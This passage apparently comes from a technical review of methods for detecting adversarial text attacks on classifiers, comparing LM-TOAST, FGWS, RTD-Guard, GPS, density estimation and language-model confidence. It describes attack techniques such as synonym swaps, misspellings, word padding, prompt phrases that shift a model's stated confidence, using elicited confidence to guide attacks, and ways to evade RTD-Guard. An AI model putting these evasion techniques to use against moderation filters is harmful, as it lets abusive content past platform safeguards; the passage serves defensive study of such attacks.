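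The true-or-false task comes from earlier work, including the 2022 paper, in which Chen, Yuan and colleagues found that models judging their own answers did about as well as a separate T5 judging another model's answers. On Civil Comments, the separate judge gave an average confidence of 77% to correct labels and 1% to wrong ones, while a model judging itself gave 81% and 2%. The benefit therefore comes from training on examples of mistakes and doesn't require a model to have special access to its own reasoning. Since "toxic" labels were usually wrong in this dataset, the confidence in wrong labels may be so low partly because the judges learned to give that label low confidence.

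The order of training also mattered. Training T5 on comments first and on the true-or-false task afterwards reduced its accuracy at labelling comments from 86% to 75%. Training on both tasks at once, as LM-TOAST does, avoided this loss.

These earlier judges learned from a large set of labelled texts that the classifier hadn't seen in training. Practitioners often have few such texts to spare, so LM-TOAST produces its examples of mistakes from the training data. But a model makes few mistakes on texts it has trained on, so Chen and colleagues use *cross-annotation*. They split the training data into two halves, train a model on the first half and use it to label the second, then swap the halves and repeat. Every text then has a prediction from a model that didn't train on it, which they can check against the true label.

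An accuracy of 86% on 48,000 comments would produce about 6,700 mistakes. Setting aside only a tenth of the data would produce about 670. Splitting the data into more than two parts didn't improve the results, and each extra part requires another round of training.

Correct predictions still far outnumber mistakes, so LM-TOAST discards correct ones at random until the two groups are the same size. Preliminary experiments supported this. With a fixed number of examples, the judge did best when exactly half were mistakes. When Chen and colleagues kept all the examples of one kind and added more of the other, the results first got worse, and even large additions barely helped.

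LM-TOAST also makes edited copies of the mistakes by randomly replacing words with synonyms from WordNet, inserting or repeating words, swapping neighbouring words, or deleting words. Adding these copies directly to the other examples had little effect or made the judge worse, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the quality of the copies. They therefore use the copies only to make the judge's answers consistent.

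Let $x$ be a comment, $y$ its true label, $\hat{y}$ the label predicted during cross-annotation, and $c$ the correct answer ("True" or "False") to whether $\hat{y}$ is right. If $x'$ is an edited copy of $x$, and $F$ gives the model's probabilities, the training minimizes

$$\text{CE}(F(x), y) + \text{CE}(F(x, \hat{y}), c) + \alpha\,\text{KL}\big(F(x, \hat{y}),\, F(x', \hat{y})\big)$$

CE, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, so the first term trains the model to label comments and the second trains it to judge labels. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the model answers "True" with probability 20% for the original mistake and 50% for the edited copy, the divergence is 0.19. It is zero if the two probabilities are equal. The third term applies only to mistakes, and its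 weight $\alpha$ is 0.1.

In the preliminary experiments, the judge's AUROC on Civil Comments fell only from 86.98% to 83.89% when its input included the comment but not the predicted label. Chen and colleagues conclude that the judge mostly estimates how difficult a text is. If that is right, LM-TOAST detects attacks when the edits make a comment resemble text that T5 tends to mislabel.

### Which parts of LM-TOAST matter

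To measure each part's contribution, Chen and colleagues removed the parts one at a time. They tested only sentiment classification, using a model trained on Amazon food reviews, and measured how well confidence separated correct predictions from ordinary mistakes. The experiment included no attacks. The table again gives the AUROC and the gap.

| Version | Food reviews | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
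| Full LM-TOAST | 87.44 / 42.46 | 79.32 / 26.37 | 73.17 / 20.21 |
| A tenth of the data instead of cross-annotation | 87.35 / 27.72 | 66.96 / 8.20 | 72.41 / 8.11 |
| No balancing | 81.50 / 19.45 | 77.03 / 20.46 | 71.69 / 15.90 |
| No edited copies | 84.37 / 37.88 | 74.14 / 19.73 | 74.09 / 17.76 |
| Consistency term at full weight | 80.56 / 17.57 | 77.92 / 29.34 | 75.18 / 22.10 |

Cross-annotation hardly affected the AUROC on food reviews but changed it by 12 points on film reviews, which were unlike the training data. Balancing mattered more for food reviews. Giving the consistency term its full weight lowered the AUROC by seven points on food reviews and raised it by two on tweets. The small differences mean little, because the full method's results had a standard deviation of 1.1 to 2.4 points across three training runs.

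Overall, LM-TOAST improved the ranking of ordinary mistakes only modestly. On food reviews, plain confidence already had an AUROC of 85.80%, and on Civil Comments the AUROC rose from 90.33% to 92.01%. Chen and colleagues also calculated the share of texts the classifier could label by itself with 95% accuracy, leaving the rest to people. LM-TOAST raised this share from 84.7% to 88.0% on Civil Comments. On the tweets with implied hate speech, the share was below 0.2% with either method.

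AUROC increased more for attacks, by 3.5 to 9.7 points. No version without edited copies was tested on the attacks, so it isn't clear which part of LM-TOAST produced these increases.

### Better ranking and a longer scale

LM-TOAST's gaps of 42.66 to 49.56 points are two to three times as wide as those of plain confidence, but much of the increase comes from its scale, which starts at 0% instead of 50%. Replacing each plain confidence value of $c$ percent with $2c - 100$ stretches it to the same scale, so 50% becomes 0% and 100% stays the same. This doubles every gap and leaves the AUROC unchanged. The table compares the stretched gaps with those of LM-TOAST.

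| Attack | Increase in AUROC | Plain gap | Plain gap, stretched | LM-TOAST gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 9.7 | 15.7 | 31.3 | 42.7 |
| TextBugger | 6.9 | 17.7 | 35.4 | 45.8 |
| BERT-Attack | 3.5 | 21.6 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| HotFlip | 4.4 | 19.0 | 38.0 | 49.6 |
| ROCKET | 8.6 | 14.2 | 28.5 | 42.8 |

Stretching accounts for more than nine tenths of the increase in the gap for BERT-Attack and half of it for ROCKET. The AUROC is better evidence that LM-TOAST is a real improvement, because stretching cannot raise it.

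The scale also affects another comparison, in which Chen and colleagues mixed the attacked comments with 1,000 clean ones and calculated macro-F1 at a range of thresholds. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding attacks and one for recognizing clean comments. They report that LM-TOAST did better at every threshold. But a detector that uses plain confidence with two labels flags nothing at a threshold of 50% or below, which gives a macro-F1 of only 33% when the groups are the same size. Its useful thresholds are all above 50%, and many are probably above 90%. Comparing the two detectors at the same threshold therefore favours LM-TOAST. A fairer test would compare them at the same false positive rate.

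### The resemblance between the edited copies and the attacks

PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, and so do LM-TOAST's edited copies. LM-TOAST was therefore trained on edits much like those of PWWS, and its AUROC increased the most on that attack. The similarity may explain the increase, but the results for other attacks fit this explanation less well. ROCKET had the second-largest increase, although LM-TOAST's training included no misspellings. BERT-Attack had the smallest, although it replaces words as PWWS does.

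LM-TOAST edits only comments that the classifier got wrong, so the judge's training data includes no edited comments with correct labels. The consistency term trains the judge to give each edited copy the same output as the original, usually "False". The judge could therefore learn to treat odd wording in general as a reason to output "False". This would help against every attack that makes text look odd, so it could explain more of the results than practice on specific edits.

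Lowering confidence whenever the wording is odd would also cause false alarms, because many people write comments with missing words, unusual word order or typing errors. To test whether LM-TOAST does this, one could make random edits of the same kinds to clean comments, keep those the classifier still labels correctly, and measure how far LM-TOAST's confidence falls. One could also train LM-TOAST without edited copies and repeat the attack test.

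### Missing details of the attack test

Chen and colleagues trained each model three times and report the variation between runs for ordinary mistakes, but not for the attacks. The larger increases in AUROC are probably real, because the AUROC for plain confidence on Civil Comments had a standard deviation of only 0.99 points between runs. The 3.5-point increase for BERT-Attack is less certain.

More seriously, the description mentions attacks on a T5 model but doesn't indicate that Chen and colleagues repeated them against the version trained with LM-TOAST. If they didn't, they tested LM-TOAST on texts made to fool another model. An attacker facing a filter that uses LM-TOAST would search for edits that change that filter's label, and might find different ones. Such an attacker could also target the "True" probability, which would be an even harder test.

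The HotFlip result is hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues don't say whether they used the letter-changing or the word-changing version. The version in *TextAttack* can change at most two words. Replacing two words in a 53-word comment would probably change its label only if the classifier was already unsure about it. If Chen and colleagues used a version with a similar limit, that could explain why HotFlip was the easiest attack to detect. Ebrahimi and colleagues' optional confidence target, if set high, would make HotFlip harder to detect.

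It is also uncertain how many of the 1,000 comments for each attack kept their original meaning. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) found that programs for attacking toxicity filters often produce invalid or ambiguous texts. It counts an example as successful only if it is toxic in meaning, reads like natural and reasonably grammatical writing, and fools the filter. The attack test on Civil Comments required only that the label change.

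The human ratings that Chen, Gao and colleagues collected show how much this could matter. By those ratings, at most 35% of BERT-Attack's texts kept some of their meaning. If the same share did here, plain confidence could have an AUROC anywhere between 46% and 100% on those texts. For ROCKET, the share is 98%, and the AUROC would be between 76.8% and 78.8%. ROCKET also imitates what people who post abuse do, so the AUROC of 77.23% on all its texts is probably the most useful single figure here for someone who runs a comment filter.

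All these results come from one dataset and one family of models. T5 is small by the standards of 2026, and the toxicity task has only two labels. A news classifier with four topics can have much lower confidence at its decision boundary, and the order of the attacks could easily differ for such a classifier.

### Sentences that people wrote to fool a model

Attack programs edit an existing text step by step, but people can also write new text that a model gets wrong. ANLI is a collection of such texts, which people wrote over three rounds with feedback from a model. Each item is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first by answering "yes", "no" or "maybe".

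Chen and colleagues trained T5 on ordinary sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset and tested whether its confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones.

| Source of confidence | MNLI: AUROC / gap | ANLI: AUROC / gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 82.08 / 12.25 | 44.14 / −2.31 |
| Temperature scaling | 82.08 / 18.30 | 44.14 / −2.89 |
| Label smoothing | 80.51 / 10.12 | 43.07 / −2.91 |
| LM-TOAST | 82.74 / 33.53 | 43.97 / −6.69 |

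On ANLI, all four did worse than guessing, because wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than correct ones. LM-TOAST didn't fix this, and its wider range of scores made the gap larger. In the 2022 paper, T5 answered only 31% of the ANLI items correctly, about the rate of random guessing among three answers, but its mean confidence was 86%.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the way people built ANLI is partly responsible. A more specific explanation is that attack programs approach the decision boundary in small steps and stop once they cross it, whereas a person who writes a misleading sentence pair from scratch may just as well find one on which the model is confidently wrong.

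This test compares correct and wrong answers within ANLI, whereas an attack detector has to separate misleading texts from ordinary ones. In Chen, Yuan and colleagues' results, average plain confidence fell from 94.85% on MNLI to 85.58% on ANLI, while the average confidence of a separate T5 judge fell from 79.43% to 41.67%. A trained judge might therefore recognize ANLI items as unusual, even though it couldn't tell which of them the classifier had got wrong. Neither paper reports an AUROC for separating ANLI from MNLI.

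## Detectors that use more than one confidence value

If a classifier labels an attacked comment "benign" with 97% confidence, a confidence detector can't distinguish it from a clean comment with the same confidence. A detector can get more information by editing the text and measuring how the classifier's output changes, or by examining the numbers the classifier computes before it outputs a label. Detectors of both kinds often have AUROCs above 90%. But confidence alone also does well on most of the same attacks, and some of these detectors fail on edits they weren't designed for.

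### Replacing rare words

The rare words that synonym attacks insert can help reveal the attacks. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) found that the words PWWS removed from IMDB film reviews were typically about 12 times as frequent in the training data as the words it inserted. Synonyms chosen at random were even rarer than the ones PWWS inserted.

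Their detector, FGWS, tries to undo the swaps. It looks for words whose frequency in the training data is below a threshold and finds possible replacements for each, using WordNet and a set of word vectors. It then substitutes the most frequent replacement, provided that it is more common than the word already there. Finally, it runs the classifier on the new text $x'$ and calculates how far the probability of the original prediction $\hat{y}$ has fallen:

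$$P(\hat{y} \mid x) - P(\hat{y} \mid x')$$

FGWS flags the text if the fall exceeds a second threshold. In one example, a classifier based on RoBERTa was 99.9% confident that "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" was positive. PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and the classifier switched to "negative" with 56.3% confidence. FGWS restored both words, and the probability of "negative" fell by about 56 percentage points.

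A confidence detector could also have caught that text, because 56.3% is low. FGWS is more useful when the classifier is confident in the wrong label. If the probability of "negative" had been 95%, restoring the two words would have lowered it by about 95 points. Yoo and colleagues tested this by letting two synonym-swapping attacks continue until the classifier gave the wrong label with over 90% confidence. FGWS's AUROC rose by 0.8 to 2.5 points.

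FGWS needs only one extra run of the classifier, but it also needs some adversarial examples for choosing the frequency threshold. Mozes and colleagues used examples from a simple synonym attack, and set the second threshold to flag at most 10% of clean validation texts. FGWS then caught 76.4% of PWWS attacks on a RoBERTa classifier of IMDB reviews, with a false positive rate of 9.3%. Yoo and colleagues measured 92.1% at a false positive rate of 10%. Part of the difference may be because they chose the frequency threshold separately for each attack, which an operator couldn't do for an unknown attack.

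FGWS is worse at detecting attacks that insert words that are more common. With a BERT classifier on IMDB reviews, its AUROC was 90.8% against PWWS but only 70.9% against BAE. An attacker could also avoid rare words deliberately, but when Mozes and colleagues allowed only replacements as frequent as the original words, the attacks became much less successful because they had fewer words to choose from.

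### Removing words

Another way to test a prediction is to remove words from the text, as *"That Is a Suspicious Reaction!"* (Mosca, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) does. According to Zhu and colleagues, the method deletes each word in turn, records how the classifier's output changes, and gives the list of changes to a second classifier trained to recognize attacks. In a clean review, several words usually express the same opinion, so deleting one has little effect. If an attack has pushed a text just past the decision boundary, deleting one of the inserted words may be enough to restore the original label.

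Word-level logit variation runs the classifier one extra time for every word, or about 161 times for a typical IMDB review. It took 384 seconds to check 2,444 short news texts, which the classifier alone could label in 8.9 seconds. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, it had an AUROC of 95.3% at detecting PWWS attacks on IMDB.

RTD-Guard saves time by masking only suspicious words. It finds them with ELECTRA, a language model whose training resembles a word-level attack. During that training, one network replaces some of the words in a text with plausible alternatives, and a second network is trained to spot the replacements. RTD-Guard uses the second network without further training. It masks the five tokens that this network rates as most likely to be replacements, runs the classifier again and squares the change in the probability of the original prediction. The default threshold for the squared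 change is 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 30 percentage points.

For example, a classifier labelled a news item about an email scam "Sci/Tech" with 97% confidence. An attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier switched to "World" with 54% confidence. RTD-Guard masked most of the inserted words, and the classifier then gave "Sci/Tech" 96%. The probability of "World" therefore fell by at least 50 points, which gives a score of at least 0.25.

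RTD-Guard had an AUROC between 96.5% and 98.9% on three datasets and four word-level attacks, including 98.0% against PWWS on IMDB. It had the highest AUROC of the seven detectors in 11 of the 12 comparisons. It needs one extra run of the classifier and one run of a version of ELECTRA trained on the language of the text. It took 35.3 seconds on the same 2,444 news texts.

Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, also mask words, but measure the effect inside the classifier. GPS uses gradients to find the 20 most important words and masks them one at a time. If $\mathbf{e}$ is the average of the final layer's outputs for the whole text, and $\mathbf{e}_k$ is the same average with word $k$ masked, the sensitivity to that word is

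$$s_k = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{e} \cdot \mathbf{e}_k}{\lVert \mathbf{e} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{e}_k \rVert}$$

This is zero if masking the word leaves the direction of $\mathbf{e}$ unchanged. A small neural network, trained on clean and adversarial texts, then classifies the text from the whole pattern of importance and sensitivity. The average sensitivity was 0.028 for adversarial texts and 0.014 for clean ones. The ratio between the two averages was almost the same when GPS masked random words, which suggests that the instability affects the whole text, not just the most important words. However, detection was less accurate with random words.

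GPS was between 75.5% and 96.8% accurate across three datasets, two classifiers and three attacks (TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug). Tuck and Verma summarize the accuracy as over 85%, but five of the six results for BERT-Attack were lower. GPS would need much less computation if it masked five words instead of 20, and would be hardly less accurate.

### Scoring internal features

The last layer of a BERT classifier represents a text as 768 numbers, called features, and computes the logits from them. Yoo and colleagues' *robust density estimation* measures how typical these features are for the label the classifier chose. The classifier has already computed the features, so the method needs no extra run. It also needs no adversarial examples, but it needs access to the model's internals.

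It first compresses the features of up to 8,000 training texts to 100 numbers each, using a method that keeps the directions in which the texts differ most. It then fits a multidimensional bell curve to the texts with each label. Let $\mu_k$ be the centre of the curve for label $k$, and let the matrix $\Sigma_k$ describe its spread. For a new text with compressed features $z$ and predicted label $k$, the distance from the centre is given by

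$$d^2 = (z - \mu_k)^{\top}\, \Sigma_k^{-1}\, (z - \mu_k)$$

The likelihood under the curve is proportional to $e^{-d^2/2}$, and the detector flags texts with low likelihood. Dividing by the spread adjusts for some features varying more than others. Suppose there are only two features, which are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A text two units from the centre along the first has $d^2 = 1$, but a text two units away along the second has $d^2 = 16$.

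This division is also why the detector has to compress the features. The original 768 features hardly vary in some directions, so dividing by the spread turns a tiny estimation error into a huge distance. A few unusual training texts can also distort the curve, so the detector fits it to the most tightly grouped texts. On IMDB with BERT, a bell curve fitted to the uncompressed features had an AUROC of 92.4% against PWWS. Compressing the features raised it to 94.6%, and also leaving out unusual texts raised it to 95.2%.

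That is 4.4 points higher than FGWS. But at a false positive rate of 10%, density estimation caught 87.8% of the attacks and FGWS caught 88.2%. When the PWWS attack continued until the classifier was over 90% confident in the wrong label, the AUROC of density estimation fell to 92.4%, while that of FGWS rose to 92.2%. Pushing a text further past the decision boundary makes its features more typical of the wrong label but doesn't make its words more common.

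In *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023) replace the bell curve with a method that assumes nothing about the shape of the data. Their detector projects the features of the training texts and the new text onto a line in a random direction, then cuts the line at a random point. It records the share of training texts that fall on the same side as the new text, and averages this share over 10,000 cuts. A text in the middle of the training texts usually falls on the more crowded side, so it gets a higher average than a text at the edge.

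This detector had an average AUROC of 92.0% for BERT across nine attacks and three datasets. But it had to flag 32.1% of the clean inputs to catch 90% of the adversarial ones. On a platform with 100 adversarial messages among 10,000, it would raise almost 3,200 false alarms to catch 90 of them.

Colombo and colleagues also applied the method to the logits alone and got an AUROC of 91.9%, so the hundreds of internal features add almost nothing. Logits contain more information than confidence alone, because the logit detector can give different scores to two texts with the same confidence. It can also flag a text for being more extreme than the training texts, which a low-confidence alarm never does.

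The table compares what the six detectors need.

| Detector | Signal | Extra classifier runs per text | Access to the classifier | Needs adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | Fall in confidence when common words replace rare ones | 1 | Probabilities | Yes, to choose a threshold |
| Logit variation | Reactions to deleting each word | 1 per word | Outputs | Yes, for training |
| RTD-Guard | Change in confidence when five suspicious tokens are masked | 1, plus a run of ELECTRA | Probabilities | No |
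| GPS | Internal changes when important words are masked | 20, plus a gradient calculation | Internals | Yes, for training |
| Density estimation | Likelihood of the features under a bell curve | None | Internals | No |
| Colombo and colleagues' detector | Position among the training texts | None | Internals or logits | No |

### How much the extra information adds

None of the studies that introduced FGWS, density estimation, RTD-Guard, GPS or Colombo and colleagues' detector used the classifier's plain confidence as a baseline. Colombo and colleagues report a baseline labelled "softmax", but it measures how predictable the text is under GPT-2, a separate language model.

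The closest comparison uses Chiang and Lee's AUROCs for plain confidence on Yoo and colleagues' adversarial examples. Unlike Chiang and Lee, Yoo and colleagues kept the classifier's errors among the clean inputs. These make up about 8% of IMDB reviews, 6% of news texts and 8% of short film reviews. If these errors have the same confidences as adversarial examples, the AUROC for them is 50%. For PWWS on IMDB, plain confidence would then have an AUROC of

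$$0.919 \times 98\% + 0.081 \times 50\% = 94.1\%$$

The table makes the same adjustment for other attacks on BERT classifiers.

| Texts | Attack | Plain confidence | Plain confidence, adjusted | FGWS | Density estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | PWWS | 98% | 94% | 90.8% | 95.2% |
| IMDB reviews | BAE | 97% | 93% | 70.9% | 96.9% |
| IMDB reviews | Strict TextFooler | 82% | 79% | 78.4% | 98.7% |
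| News | PWWS | 94% | 91% | 90.8% | 95.4% |
| News | BAE | 89% | 87% | 71.3% | 96.9% |
| News | Strict TextFooler | 88% | 86% | 71.9% | 97.5% |
| Short film reviews | PWWS | 88% | 85% | 86.7% | 86.6% |
| Short film reviews | BAE | 75% | 73% | 60.3% | 81.0% |

On these rough estimates, FGWS does better than plain confidence in only one of the eight cases, so running the classifier a second time doesn't necessarily improve detection. Density estimation does better in all eight, by about one point for PWWS on IMDB and 19 points for the strict version of TextFooler. Someone who already has access to the model's internals therefore has good reason to use them.

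These figures also show why the AUROCs in this section can't be compared directly with those for Civil Comments. Plain confidence had an AUROC of 74.91% against PWWS on Civil Comments, about 20 points below density estimation on IMDB. But plain confidence probably has an AUROC of about 94% on IMDB, so nearly all of that gap comes from differences between the tests rather than the detectors. The Civil Comments experiment used shorter texts, a different task and a different classifier that made more errors. None of the studies of these detectors tested them on Civil Comments.

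### Dependence on the type of attack

Chen, Gao and colleagues tested FGWS on successful attacks from Advbench. The table shows the share of these attacks that FGWS detected. The last column is for the stronger of two settings of DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words.

| Dataset | PWWS | BERT-Attack | ROCKET | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSOL (hateful and offensive tweets) | 89.8% | 33.5% | 30.0% | 1.4% |
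| Jigsaw2018 (toxic Wikipedia comments) | 70.9% | 22.4% | 22.3% | 3.5% |
| Amazon-LB (unverified reviews) | 69.6% | 43.9% | 35.1% | 11.9% |
| CGFake (computer-generated reviews) | 7.4% | 6.4% | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| EDENCE (sensitive information) | 58.8% | 33.9% | 15.8% | 1.9% |
| FAS (sensitive information) | 71.2% | 37.9% | 13.1% | 1.8% |

FGWS fails on misspellings, probably because it has nothing to replace them with. A string such as "foo^lish" is rare, but it has no synonyms in WordNet and usually no word vector. ROCKET also pads toxic text by adding the word "peace" 180 times, and FGWS leaves this word alone because it is common. Even if FGWS repaired every misspelling, the padding could still keep the label wrong.

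The type of attack isn't the only factor, since FGWS caught just 7.4% of PWWS examples on CGFake. Chen, Gao and colleagues don't report the false positive rate. If it was close to the 10% that Mozes and colleagues aimed for, FGWS was no better than random flagging at detecting any of these four attacks on CGFake.

FGWS is best at catching the attacks that pose the least threat to a moderation filter. PWWS changed the label of only 9.9% of the hateful tweets. Multiplying this by the share that FGWS missed, about 1% of the tweets would get past both the classifier and the detector, compared with 38% for BERT-Attack and 51% for ROCKET.

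Detectors that don't depend on word frequency work better against misspellings. On IMDB with BERT, density estimation had an AUROC of 91.0% against an attack that imitates typing errors. Colombo and colleagues' detector had an average AUROC of 94.6% against TextBugger, compared with 91.3% against PWWS. Of the nine attacks, it did worst against the typing-error attack, with an AUROC of 85.8%, and it flagged 68.9% of clean inputs when set to catch 90% of those attacks.

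GPS detected character edits well, with 89.5% to 96.8% accuracy against DeepWordBug, but its results depend on the attacks used to train it. A version trained on DeepWordBug had an F1 score of 94.3% on that attack but only 64.9% on BERT-Attack, which is below the 66.7% that flagging every text in a balanced test set would give. Training on TextFooler worked better, with F1 scores of 91.5% on DeepWordBug and 83.9% on BERT-Attack.

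Zhu and colleagues didn't test RTD-Guard on character edits, arguing that spelling checkers can often filter them out. That is optimistic, given how many of TextBugger's attacks on Perspective survived spelling correction. Neither RTD-Guard nor GPS has results against an adaptive attacker. Such an attacker could try to evade RTD-Guard, which masks only five tokens, by spreading the changes over many more words or by choosing replacements that ELECTRA scores as natural.

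## Confidence from large language models used as classifiers

The T5 and BERT classifiers in the earlier experiments were all trained on labelled texts for their task. Many filters now skip that step and instead send the comment to a large language model with an instruction such as "Label this comment toxic or benign" and perhaps a few labelled examples. The model returns a label, and its confidence can be read either from the probability it gives to the label's token or from a figure it writes in its answer, such as "toxic, 90%".

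### Label probabilities

A language model produces text one token at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the labels start with different tokens, we can read their probabilities at the step where the answer begins. Suppose "toxic" gets 60%, "benign" gets 15%, and all other tokens share 25%. Leaving out the other tokens gives "toxic" a confidence of 60/75, or 80%. T5's confidence on Civil Comments came from its label words in much the same way.

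Confidence is harder to compute when labels begin with the same text. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) gives the examples "card_arrived" and "card_declined", which a program has to follow token by token. Some services don't reveal token probabilities. An operator can then ask the same question many times and count the answers, but 20 answers give a confidence in steps of five percentage points.

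Label probabilities also depend on the prompt. Dhar and colleagues measured this effect using calibration error, the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. A classifier that is always 90% confident but right only 70% of the time has a calibration error of 20%. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, had a calibration error of 46.5% in detecting harmful requests to chatbots when the examples in its prompt were chosen randomly, and 24.9% when they were similar to the text being classified.

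Overconfidence alone does not harm a confidence detector, but choosing different prompt examples for each text could change how the texts rank by confidence. A confidence of 90% may mean something different from one prompt to the next.

### How good calibration on clean text has become

Dhar and colleagues correct a language model's confidence with a small separate network called CalibFormer. The language model predicts the label of each labelled example in the prompt using the examples before it, and CalibFormer receives the confidence and accuracy of each prediction. It uses this and the language model's confidence on the new text to estimate the probability that its label for the new text is right. Dhar and colleagues trained CalibFormer on three language models and ten tasks, then tested it on other models and tasks.

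Two of the test sets involve toxic or harmful text. The table shows the calibration error before and after the correction when the prompt contains random examples.

| Model | Toxic comments, before | After | Harmful requests, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 19.9% | 9.0% | 46.5% | 9.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 15.2% | 5.9% | 25.3% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.4% | 3.4% | 16.3% | 7.7% |

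On four other tasks, the correction reduced the average error of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 12.2% to 4.5%. So a prompted classifier can be reasonably well calibrated on clean text, though it often needs correction.

Dhar and colleagues didn't test whether any of this helps to detect attacks. If every prompt contains the same examples and there are only two labels, CalibFormer's output depends only on the original confidence. If the output always rises with that confidence, the AUROC would stay the same, as it does with temperature scaling. If the examples differ from text to text, the correction might put the confidences back on a common scale and improve their order.

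### Figures that the model writes

Asking the model for a numerical confidence score works with any service, even one that returns only text. But the model generates this score as text, and it need not match the label's token probability.

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, found that the models they tested rarely stated low confidence. Stated confidence also seems to move in large steps. When an attack lowered GPT-3.5's confidence on yes-or-no questions, the average drop was almost exactly five percentage points under several different attacks. The mean before the attack was about 96%, so most of the stated values were probably 95% or 100%.

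Such coarse figures make it hard to set a threshold. Suppose a model states only 95% or 90%. It gives 95% to six in ten clean inputs and four in ten adversarial examples, and 90% to the rest. If each clean input is paired with each adversarial example, the clean input has the higher figure in 36% of pairs and the two tie in 48%. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 60%. The operator can either flag nothing or flag every input given 90%, including four in ten clean inputs, so no threshold gives a false positive rate of 5%.

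Wording in the prompt can change a model's stated confidence without changing its answer. Obadinma and Zhu added short phrases to questions for GPT-3.5. "I'm 25% confident" lowered its mean stated confidence from about 95% to 32%, and changed only 3% of the answers that had been correct. "I'm 100% confident" raised the mean to 100% and changed 7% of those answers. The same phrases had much less effect in the system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions. This is a problem for a filter, because an attacker controls the comment rather than the system prompt.

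### Stated confidence when the wording changes

Obadinma and Zhu's main experiments used multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, questions about common misconceptions, and yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer. They tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 most thoroughly, and repeated part of the work on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. All four models are old by late-2026 standards.

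The study adapted TextBugger and TextFooler to use the model's stated confidence in place of probabilities, and added two simpler attacks. One makes random typing errors, and the other replaces, swaps or deletes words. Each attack kept an edit only if the stated confidence fell, and stopped when the answer changed. Such texts should be unusually easy to catch with a confidence detector, because the attacks deliberately lower confidence.

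Even so, mean confidence changed little. On the two larger models, the adapted TextBugger and the word edits lowered it by four to seven points on average, while changing 13% to 27% of the previously correct answers. Confidence fell further when the model had to rate each step of its reasoning separately, and it also started lower. On yes-or-no questions, the word edits lowered GPT-4o's mean confidence from 80% to 65% with this method, and from 89% to 83% when the model gave only an answer and a confidence score.

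Another test removed the most important words from each question one by one. Answers changed more and more often, but mean confidence stayed within 15 points of its starting value even after most of the question was gone. Replacing a few words with synonyms is therefore unlikely to change confidence much.

Obadinma and Zhu report that attacks changed up to 100% of the correct answers, but one of the conditions behind that figure seems to have had very few correct answers to change. Its percentages are consistent with only seven correct answers to 200 four-choice questions, where guessing would get about 50. In that condition, Llama-3-8B reasoned before answering, and the program that extracted its answers may often have failed to find one.

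### The nearest thing to a detection test

One smaller experiment comes closer to the question of detection. It used film reviews from AdvGLUE, a collection of texts that attack programs and people had edited to mislead language models. Nobody had aimed these edits at stated confidence. GPT-3.5 labelled all the original reviews correctly and about 86% of the edited ones. (Llama-3-8B was right on only 44% to 62% of the originals, close to guessing, so its results say little.)

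The table shows GPT-3.5's mean stated confidence for four ways of asking. The last column gives the estimated confidence gap for successful attacks, assuming the edited reviews that GPT-3.5 still labelled correctly had the same mean confidence as the originals.

| What the model was asked for | Originals | All edited reviews | Estimated gap, successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and figure | 92.7% | 90.4% | 17 points |
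| Reasoning, then answer and figure | 93.5% | 89.7% | 29 points |
| A figure for every step | 90.3% | 85.6% | 34 points |
| Average over three reasoned answers | 94.6% | 90.7% | 27 points |

With the first method, for example, the model mislabeled 13.7% of the edited reviews. If these reviews account for the whole 2.3-point fall in average confidence, the model's confidence on them fell by an average of 2.3 / 0.137, or about 17 points.

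These estimates are probably too high, because the edits may also have lowered confidence on reviews that kept the right label. But they show that a fall of two to five points over all edited texts doesn't rule out a gap as wide as the 14 to 22 points found for T5. Obadinma and Zhu also found that stated confidence changed most where the answer changed, which is consistent with a wide gap. Stated confidence may well still help to detect adversarial text, though it would be a weaker and coarser signal.

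None of the studies in this section reports an AUROC for using a prompted language model's confidence to separate clean text from reworded text. Measuring it would take little effort. It requires successful attacks on one such classifier, an equal number of clean inputs, and both kinds of confidence for every text.

### A guide for attackers

Stated confidence can also help the attacker. A service that returns only labels withholds the probabilities that guide attacks such as PWWS. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, found that asking the model for its confidence restored much of this guidance. Their attack succeeded more often than the label-only attacks they compared it with, against both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on film reviews, news topics and yes-or-no questions. It worked even though the stated confidence had a calibration error of between 5% and 15%.

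In one example, replacing two words changed a film review's label from positive to negative, with 78% confidence. Three more replacements raised the confidence in the wrong label to 97%. This is only one text, but the confidence followed the same pattern as in BERT classifiers when an attack continues past the decision boundary.

An operator who wants to use a model's stated confidence to detect adversarial text can keep the confidence private and publish only the label. This deprives attackers of their easiest source of guidance, unless they can change the output format by adding a request to the comment.

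### False evidence added to the text

Another kind of attack adds a false claim without changing the original wording. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Fast to Doubt?*, tested it on four "decision models", which choose from a list of options and return a probability for each without writing out any reasoning. The models were given 1,440 small calculations on simulated web pages. For example, one page listed A as 2 and B as 3, and the models had to decide whether A was greater than B.

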